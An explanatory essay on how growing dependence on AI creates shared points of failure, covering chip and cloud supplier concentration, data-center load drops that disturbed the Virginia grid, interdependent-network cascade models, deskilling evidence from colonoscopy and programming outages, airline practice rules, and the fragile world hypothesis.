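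Contracts can also be a shared cause of failure. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as reserving the right to take back the computers if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk, which is reasonable because Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

Spreading one model over several suppliers also has drawbacks. Anthropic has to tune Claude separately for each kind of accelerator, and InfoQ reports that a compiler bug affected one Claude model for almost two weeks. Separate suppliers also need separate safeguards. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off one region that served ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that after service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against attacks disrupted it again. The incident lasted nearly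 seven hours.

A backup provider also needs spare capacity. Suppose three providers of equal size serve everyone, and when one fails, its customers split evenly between the other two. The load on each remaining provider rises by half, so each must normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity to absorb the increase. If two fail together, the third can serve everyone only if it normally runs at no more than one-third. Providers that are short of chips will not leave two-thirds of them idle. Customers can pay to reserve capacity, but most will probably buy a backup that can serve them only when few others need it.

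Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Their developers publish the weights, so a hospital can run a model on its own computers and keep using it through a cloud failure, network congestion or a contract dispute. The local machine probably contains chips made by TSMC, but that dependence hardly matters once the machine is installed. The hospital must buy the machine before an emergency and have electricity to run it. A model small enough to run on a few local accelerators will usually be less capable than the best hosted ones. That is acceptable for drafting routine notes, but less so for difficult questions. The hospital could use the model for routine notes every day, so that staff learn its weaknesses and the machine doesn't sit idle.

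Stockpiles protect only against a halt in production, and accelerators are a poor choice for storage. If new ones offer twice the performance for the same price every two years, a chip left in a warehouse for two years loses half its value without being used. Buyers would do better to install the chip, use it for tasks that can wait, such as experiments, and switch it to urgent work in an emergency. Spare parts, industrial gases and other supplies that keep their value are better to stockpile. But memory and equipment were already scarce in 2026, so a large buyer who stockpiled them would have made the shortage worse for everyone else.

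Factories outside Taiwan help with the same slow kind of loss, but they share more suppliers with Taiwan's factories than their distance suggests. Samsung and Intel would keep working if Taiwan stopped, but they also buy EUV machines from ASML. Engineers would also have to adapt a design made for TSMC to the new factory's process and test it again, which can take a year or more. A company that wants this protection would need to have at least one useful chip made at a second factory in normal times, and accept that it will probably cost more or run slower than the same chip from TSMC.

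## Data centers and power grids that depend on each other

A data center can't run without electricity, so its owner installs batteries and diesel generators for backup. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time, and demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. These data centers ran many kinds of online services, not just AI, but demand for AI is a large part of why companies are now building so many more of them.

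The data centers kept running, but the sudden drop in their demand disturbed the grid. Generators have to match demand from second to second. When demand drops suddenly, they produce too much, and the frequency and voltage of the supply rise. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. The disturbance that evening was mild. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage back to normal.

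### How sensible settings acted as one

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Most short circuits on power lines are brief, so utilities program the lines to switch back on automatically. This one was permanent, so the line short-circuited again each time it switched back on. The voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times, at 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection worked correctly every time.

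The data centers' protection also worked as its owners intended. Batteries take over the instant the voltage dips, and in the most common designs the building returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to switch those sites back to grid power by hand. Many owners had also added a counter that moves the whole site to backup power if the voltage dips three times within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" in the presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

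The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and stayed away for hours.

No single owner had made a mistake. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centers' power systems at Amazon Web Services, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that an unnecessary switch to batteries costs an owner nothing, while a failed rack of servers is very expensive. The settings made sense when data centers were too small to noticeably affect the grid. Then the industry grew by copying the same designs from campus to campus, and those campuses all reacted to the same dips.

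This was a common-cause failure with two shared causes, the faulty line and the counter. Buying different equipment might not have helped, because owners can put the same counter on different kinds of battery system. Counters set to five dips would not have triggered, because no minute that evening contained more than four. The utility could also have spaced its attempts further apart. The utility and the owners had each chosen their settings without knowing the other's.

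### Two waves in one morning

About 1,500 megawatts of data centers in the same area disconnected again on February 17, 2025. The largest event so far came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, that data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 3.8%, slightly less than the sum of the two.

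The first wave had a common cause, like the one in 2024, but the second was a cascade, because those sites left the grid in response to the first wave. The second wave was 37% as large as the first, and no third followed. A cascade like this dies out as long as each wave is smaller than the one before. That becomes less certain as data centers grow and cluster on the same lines.

PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that the standards allow, and the grid suffered no serious damage. Still, Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that the jump in frequency was visible across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of the continent. Smaller events are much more common. In 2025, NERC counted two drops in data center demand of more than 1,000 megawatts and many of more than 100, according to Savalia. NERC (2026)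 also reviewed similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines.

### Rules for staying connected

Engineers say that equipment "rides through" a disturbance if it stays connected and soon returns to normal use. Grid operators had the same difficulty with wind and solar farms as with data centers, because owners had set the farms to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019 and binding standards came later, but rules for data centers are being introduced faster.

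In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write binding standards, with the first due by December 31 and a plan for more due by March 2027 (FERC, 2026, *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*). The first standards would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). By early December NERC and PJM had each sent FERC a proposal (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first standards will not set requirements for how large a disturbance a data center must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

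Local rules are more specific. The table draws on *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) and on draft wording from PJM (2026).

| Who sets the rule | What a data center must do | Sites that already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Texas grid operator, in force since August 2026 | Return to 90% of its earlier demand within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering | Exempt if they were running or had signed a connection agreement by mid-November 2025 |
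| PJM, September 2026 draft | The same | Comply by November 2027 or a year after opening, whichever is later, or within 90 days if they risk a cascade |
| Dominion | Ride through at least six attempts to switch a line back on | Not specified |
| American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area | Ride through at least two dips or surges in a row | Not specified |

Dominion's test uses six attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely match the voltage dips of July 2024. A site with a counter that disconnects it after three dips would fail that test. The same site could pass American Electric Power's test and still drop off the grid if the July 2024 dips happened again.

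PJM's draft covers the sites with the oldest settings, which Texas exempts. This is better for the grid but harder on owners. Some could comply by adjusting a setting, while others would need new software from the manufacturer or a redesign that takes years. Savalia, who works for one of the companies that would pay, admits that part of the existing stock can't ride through these disturbances.

### Two networks that need each other

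The grid in Virginia could run without the data centers that depended on it. When each depends on the other, a failure can pass back and forth between them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated how severe these failures can become.

The model has a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer for instructions, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still in the largest connected part of its own network.

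In a small example, six stations stand along a single line in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6. Their computers are also connected in a line, but in the order 2–4–6–1–3–5. Then station 1 fails.

| Step | What happens | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 1 fails. The other five stations are still connected. | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Computer 1 loses power. It sat in the middle of its line, so computers 3 and 5 are cut off and stop. | 2, 4, 6 |
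| 3 | Stations 3 and 5 lose their instructions and stop. Stations 2, 4 and 6 now have no connections to one another. | None |

Station 1 was at the end of the power line, where its loss should have mattered least. Without the computers, the other five stations would have kept running.

Single lines are unusually fragile, so Buldyrev and colleagues studied large random networks. Let p be the share of stations that survive the first shock, k the average number of neighbors each station has, and P the share still working at the end. The chance that a station has no neighbor in the working part of the network is e^(−kP). For a power network that doesn't need computers,

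P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With the computers, a station works only if its partner also has a working neighbor, so the same factor appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The power network alone falls apart when pk drops below 1, while the coupled pair falls apart when pk drops below about 2.46. The next table gives the solutions to the two equations for networks whose nodes have four neighbors on average.

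| Stations lost in the first shock | Working at the end, power network alone | Working at the end, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

Moderate shocks do only a little extra harm, so experience with them would make the system seem safer than it is. The sudden drop has the same cause as the one in Elliott and colleagues' supply networks, where a firm needs several inputs at once.

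Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which are stations or computers with very many connections, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs tolerates random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a computer with only one connection, and the hub stops working if that connection fails.

The version published in *Nature* in 2010 uses the blackout of September 28, 2003, which left nearly all of Italy without power, as its main example. It describes power station failures that took down parts of an internet network, which in turn brought down more stations, and it shows this process on maps of the two Italian networks. The example illustrates the model but does not test it. The European grid operators who investigated the blackout traced it to the transmission lines. A heavily loaded line in Switzerland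 arced to a tree, the other lines into Italy overloaded and switched off, and the country had too little domestic generation to replace the lost imports.

### When a link helps

In this model a link between the networks can only do harm, because it gives each station one more way to fail. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies links that also do some good. In their model, load arrives at random points on two grids, one unit at a time. When a point holds more than it can carry, it passes one unit to each of its neighbors, which may then become overloaded too. A link to the other grid gives an overloaded point another place to send its load.

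Adding a few links, which raised the chance that a point has a link to the other grid from 0.05% to 7.5%, reduced by 70% the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one grid. Adding more links raised the chance of such a cascade again, because more cascades arrived from the other grid and because each new link let the two grids carry more load in total, which made the largest cascades larger.

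The number of links between two grids that was best for each grid was not the best for the pair. Two grids that connect to protect themselves can make a collapse of both more severe. If one grid is larger or more heavily loaded, no single number of links is best for both, so their owners have reason to disagree about building another line.

Sand is a crude stand-in for electricity, though. When a power line fails, its power spreads over every parallel path, not just to the next point in the network, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included this behavior in a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 substations and power plants. They attached a communication network that let a control center see overloaded lines and order quick cuts in supply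 or demand. They knocked out a random 5% of the grid and varied how much of the grid the control center could reach.

They tried three versions. In the first, the communication equipment has reliable batteries and never loses power. In the second, it fails more often where more customers have lost power. In both, the more of the grid the control center could reach, the more of the country kept its electricity. More coupling made things worse only in the third version, where a generator or a customer's supply shuts down the moment its communication equipment fails.

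The outcome therefore depends on what a power station does when it loses its instructions. In the six-station example, if stations 3 and 5 keep running on their last settings when their computers stop, five of the six stations survive instead of none. Korkali and colleagues consider the version with immediate shutdown unrealistic, since engineers normally take care to prevent it. That seems fair for the grids of 2014, but the protection depends on good engineering practice, and a utility could lose it by adopting software that its equipment can't run without.

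Their control center also always chooses the best action and never sends a wrong command. In a real network, the same links could carry a faulty instruction to every station at once.

None of these models includes a complication that appeared in Virginia. Korkali and colleagues recommend backup power to keep failures from spreading between networks, and this works for a small radio or a traffic signal. But a data center can use as much electricity as a city, so switching to its own generators protects the data center while causing a shock to the grid.

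### AI in the control room

Power grids also increasingly depend on AI. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities use AI to balance loads and to spot unusual behavior on the grid. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, but a wrong forecast of demand, wind or sunshine can leave a grid short of power that afternoon, because operators decide in advance which power stations to start.

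Operators of neighboring grids share power when one has made a forecasting error, and this works best when their errors don't coincide. Suppose two grids each have a typical forecast error of 1,000 megawatts. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is about 1,400 megawatts. If both operators use the same forecasting model and it fails to predict a cloud bank that affects both grids, the combined error is 2,000 megawatts. The shared model could still be worth buying. Even if the two grids' errors were always identical, cutting each one by about 30% would bring the combined error back to about 1,400 megawatts.

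Letting AI act on the grid is a larger step. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI systems built to handle familiar kinds of uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, which break the assumptions behind their training. The July 2026 event fits this concern. It was more than twice as large as either earlier Virginia event, and its second wave began with high voltage rather than low, so a system trained on records of those events would have had few relevant examples. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest limiting how far AI may act by itself, with four levels of human oversight based on the task's complexity and the harm a mistake could do.

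The mutual dependence of data centers and power grids could do the most harm when a grid is being restarted after a blackout. Engineers start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers piece by piece. If the software that plans this work runs in a distant data center, engineers can use it only while that center's generators have fuel and the telephone and internet networks still work. A utility can avoid this problem by keeping a simpler version of the software on its own computers, with their own power supply, and practicing with it.

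### Now or later

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the fullest argument for dealing with this mutual dependence early. They point out that AI is becoming essential to running the grid, transport and communications, while AI needs power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to replace workers who could otherwise step in when it fails. They cite the internet as a precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks ever since.

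They propose applying to AI the methods that industries already use to introduce new technology safely into critical systems, before AI is too deeply built in. Their proposal is addressed to federal and state governments as well as companies. They think the money now going into AI can cover the added cost, but that the opportunity won't last. In *Powering the Future* (Regan, 2026), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University makes a similar case about security, calling the rebuilding of the grid for AI a "once-in-a-generation" chance.

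Changing a data center's design before construction is much easier than rebuilding a running site, and owners of existing sites can press for exemptions, as the Texas rule shows. If a feature costs $1 million in a new building and $5 million to add later, it is worth including at the start if the chance of needing it is above 20%, even before counting the damage it might prevent.

But people acting early also know less. A rule written after July 2024 might have dealt only with repeated voltage dips and done nothing about the second wave in 2026, which followed a rise in voltage. FERC expects the plan it ordered to change as NERC learns more. The safest things to build early are those that stay useful when the rule changes, such as settings that owners can adjust remotely, recorders that show what happened, and a way to run the equipment by hand.

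The main reply to these worries is that AI also prevents failures and speeds up repairs. Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* says that AI can predict which equipment needs maintenance, give early warnings and shorten recovery. Defenders may also need AI to keep up with attackers. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers, and argues that utilities should be able to use it in their defenses.

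AI could plausibly help power grids limit outages, but few measurements support this. Simulations by Korkali and colleagues show that a control system can stop a cascade, but the simulated system made perfect decisions and was not AI. For real grids, claims that AI shortens outages are much easier to find than records of how long customers were without power before and after it was introduced.

Such records would also miss part of the risk. Suppose AI cuts the time the average customer spends without power from 100 minutes a year to 50, but also brings a 1% chance each year of a failure that leaves everyone without power for two days. That failure adds about 29 minutes a year on average, for a total of 79, which is still less than 100. But a utility that kept careful records for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing only the improvement. It could learn more about the rare failure by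 switching the AI off on a mild afternoon, with the old system ready to take over, and timing how long its operators took to regain control.

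## Doctors and programmers who lose their AI tools

A utility that occasionally switches off its AI learns how well its operators manage without it. Few other organizations find out before an outage, and the amount of work lost in an outage depends mostly on how much people can still do. Suppose a company's AI tools are down for 20 hours a year. The company loses the equivalent of 4 hours' work if staff work at 80% of their usual pace without the tools, and 18 hours' work if they work at 10%.

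The ability to work without AI can disappear in three ways. Trained people lose a skill they have stopped using, newcomers never learn it, or the employer no longer has the staff and equipment that the old method needs. A refresher course may be enough for someone who was once good at the task, but a beginner may need years of training. Training can't make up for missing equipment, such as paper forms that a hospital ward has thrown out.

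### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 colonoscopies with the system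 in place. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The researchers could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third.

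A change in the centers' work is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas, though they were not necessarily busier, since these examinations replaced screening.

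The examinations with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier without AI. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their results with AI should have been at least as good as before. They may have become less careful even with the AI on, or there may have been less to find. The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

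Detection rates fell the most at the two centers where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain the larger drops at those two centers, but not why detection fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any additional growths that doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

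Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers argue that experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in that time for reasons other than AI. They suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors had lost a habit of attention, which they could probably recover faster than a skill.

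### Contrary results from Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later reported a trial at three Norwegian clinics that found no such evidence. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

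| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days when the AI was off) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count examinations that found an adenoma, and the Norwegian ones count those that found any polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

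After adjustment, neither Norwegian group's detection rate without AI had changed significantly. The experienced doctors' result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller fall is possible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure would also not detect a decline in spotting the smallest polyps. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

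A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, the subject of the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using AI. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish result therefore justifies a randomized trial, but not yet the belief that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

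### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers were among the heaviest early users. Many of them store their work on GitHub, a website that publicly records each change, so researchers could see what happened to their output.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian users with Austrian and French ones. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then returned to normal. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. The economists concluded that programmers had probably lost time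 finding ways around the ban. If so, the quick recovery doesn't show that they could work without ChatGPT, because some of them had regained access to it.

The finding was fragile because releases are rare and broader measures of output showed no clear fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version by the same economists that replaced the first, studied more than 36,000 users over the four business days before the ban and the four after. It found no significant change in overall output, though users closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks to be done. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Before the ban, ChatGPT may have been distracting them or giving them faulty code that took a long time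 to fix.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that a few days are too short to judge the effect, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, and beginners' output fell the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both results could be right if beginners at first finished work they already understood and then got stuck on something new.

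Neither team could see who had been using ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that many of the developers may not have been regular users. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also kept working during the ban. The Italian figures therefore average together people who lost a great deal and people who lost nothing. The ban also came at a time when few people had relied on AI for long.

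### Outages since then

By 2026 there were many more outages to study. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services and compared some of them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there run programs that profit from small price differences, and the blockchain records each new program and each trade.

When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level that day. It was at 66% two days later, perhaps because the outage had also delayed work at an earlier stage. The day after that it rose to 123%, though this could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. Programs that were already running continued to exploit price differences at their normal rate, since they have to act within milliseconds and can't wait for a language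 model.

The fall is much clearer than anything in the first days of the Italian ban, which fits with growing reliance on AI. But these traders are an unusual group, and the blockchain doesn't record who uses AI. Their programs unrelated to trading showed no significant fall. That makes a general internet problem a less likely cause, but it is slightly odd, because someone who writes trading code with AI would presumably use it for other code too.

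The traders who paused may still have known how to program. If a task takes two hours with AI and ten without, a programmer who expects the service back by evening has good reason to wait. Wu's results measure how much people prefer to work with AI, and it would take a longer outage to find out how many can't work without it.

Customer support agents coped better with losing their AI tool. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. When the assistant went down unexpectedly, agents who had used it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned its answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gains lasted best among agents who had followed its suggestions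 most closely. Such learning is plausible in a job where many questions recur and agents can learn from each suggestion. It would be less likely if the AI did the whole task and the worker never saw how.

### Newcomers who never learn

So far, AI seems to help beginners learn more often than it stops them. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse after losing the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. During the Italian ban, developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn.

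These studies leave out the people most at risk, those who have never done the work without AI. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, and most programmers in 2023 had learned to program before ChatGPT existed.

If newcomers do stop learning a skill, the loss will be slow and easy to overlook. Suppose 5% of a hospital's doctors leave each year, and none of their replacements can do a certain task without AI. After ten years, 60% of the doctors can still do it, and they can probably cover for the others in an outage. After 30 years only 21% can, and there may be too few left to teach it.

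### Staff and equipment that are gone

Workers who keep their skills still can't do all the work without AI if there are too few of them. If AI lets four clerks do the work of ten and the employer lays off the other six, the four can do only 40% of the work by hand.

This had not happened on a large scale in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and ruled out effects on hours or earnings larger than 2%. Employers had rearranged people's tasks instead. The data run only to about the end of 2024, when AI could do far less of a job by itself. They also don't measure what people can still do, and an employee who has moved to a new task may no longer be able to return to the old one at short notice.

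Evidence about equipment is even scarcer. Some hospitals, including the two in Norway, have given up paper records, but nobody seems to have counted how many organizations could still find the forms, telephone lists and older software they would need in an outage.

### What airlines do to keep pilots in practice

Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because an autopilot controls the aircraft for most of a normal flight. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it and did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

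US airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and captains must pass a check or complete simulator training about every six months. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, simulator training has had to include flying manually with unreliable speed readings, the situation the Air France crew mishandled.

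Practice has to cover the right skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still steer the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. A programmer who relies on AI might similarly remember how to write code but struggle to work out why a large system has stopped working.

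All this is expensive. If a pilot spends four of 200 working days a year on training and checks, the airline spends 2% of its pilot budget on this, not counting simulators. A hospital with 500 doctors that set aside the same share of their time would need ten more doctors to cover the lost time.

Switching off AI so that doctors can practice on real patients can harm more patients than it helps. Suppose a clinic performs 20 colonoscopies a day, or 5,000 a year. With AI, its doctors find adenomas in 33% of patients. Without it, they find adenomas in 28% if they have stayed in practice and 22% if they haven't. If the AI fails on two days a year, doctors who are out of practice would miss adenomas in two or three more patients than doctors who aren't. Switching the AI off one day in 20 for practice would cause them to miss adenomas in about 12. The doctors could practice on recorded examinations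 instead, as pilots do in simulators.

The result changes if doctors often work without AI, because the lost skill then does harm in everyday care and not just during outages. If a clinic used AI for only half its patients, as the Polish centers roughly did, its average detection rate would be 27.5%, slightly lower than if it had never bought the system.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

People abandon most old skills without missing them. Hardly anyone can use a slide rule, and this does no harm because calculators are cheap and when one breaks, the others still work. Requiring people to practice every skill machines have replaced would use up much of the time the machines save.

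The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 amid worries about attacks on electronic systems. Ships rely on the same satellites, so an attack could leave many of them unable to find their position at the same time. A crew at sea can't wait for engineers to restore the signal, and would need more than one night to learn to navigate by the stars.

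A skill is therefore worth protecting if the AI that replaces it can fail for many people at once, and if the work can't wait until the AI is back or someone relearns the task. Most colonoscopies can wait a day or two, but a patient who may be having a stroke needs someone to read the scan immediately. Most new software can also wait, but a repair needed to restore a hospital's records is urgent.

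An employer needs enough people on every shift who can work without AI, but not everyone has to keep that skill. If a hospital needs two doctors at all times who can read urgent scans without AI, and each works a fifth of the hours in a week, it needs at least ten, plus a few more to cover illness and holidays. Keeping those doctors in practice costs much less than training the whole staff.

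## The fragile world hypothesis: does growing dependence end in collapse?

An organization that loses its skilled staff and old equipment can't easily return to its old methods. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim extends this worry to civilization. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith to make plows and horseshoes, and animals to pull the plows. If one of these failed, neighbors could often help, because their farms seldom failed at the same time. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a corn farmer may be unable to run the irrigation, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed to order.

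The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes nearly certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that technology will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing and at acting together. In Manheim's version, an accumulation of useful inventions that depend on one another is enough to put civilization at risk, even if no single invention is dangerous and nobody means harm.

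### Six conditions

Manheim begins with the arithmetic of a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part fails 1% of the time, a system of 10 parts fails about 10% of the time and a system of 100 parts fails 63% of the time. But if every part has an equally reliable, independent backup, the system of 100 parts fails only 1% of the time. Growing complexity therefore leads to collapse only if protection doesn't keep up, and the hypothesis needs further assumptions to explain why it wouldn't.

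| Concerns | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Single systems | In at least one critical system, new technology keeps raising efficiency and lowering resilience | Enough inventions that favor resilience in every critical system |
| Single systems | Resources never become so abundant that resilience is easy to afford | A surplus that competition doesn't use up |
| Single systems | Much fragility stays hidden until something fails | Cheap ways to find weak points in advance |
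| The whole | Complex systems have no simpler replacement | Old methods that people keep usable |
| The whole | Failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them | Early failures that force people to simplify |
| The whole | Failures spread from system to system or share a cause | Separate suppliers and designs, and barriers between systems |

Manheim says the hypothesis is false if any of the assumptions about single systems is false. He then relaxes this a little, because a few critical systems could bring down the rest even if most technology became no more fragile.

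The argument needs all six conditions to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. The chance would be higher if the conditions tend to occur together, which is plausible because the same pressure for efficiency drives several of them.

"Nearly certain" is also a weaker claim than it seems when there is no time limit. A constant 0.1% annual risk of collapse adds up to 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. If the risk instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total chance of collapse would never exceed about 18%. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether fragility is rising or falling, and how fast.

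### Disruption, collapse and permanent collapse

A collapse changes how a society works, whereas a damaging disruption leaves it working much as before. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest defining global collapse as a rapid change to a state in which the global system can no longer meet most people's material needs. The worst case is a collapse without recovery. According to the EA Forum's *civilizational collapse*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts this as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe.

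Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. COVID-19 disrupted nearly every country at once and killed millions of people, but world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and more than recovered the next year. A fall that met Bostrom's definition would be over fifteen times as deep and last at least ten times as long.

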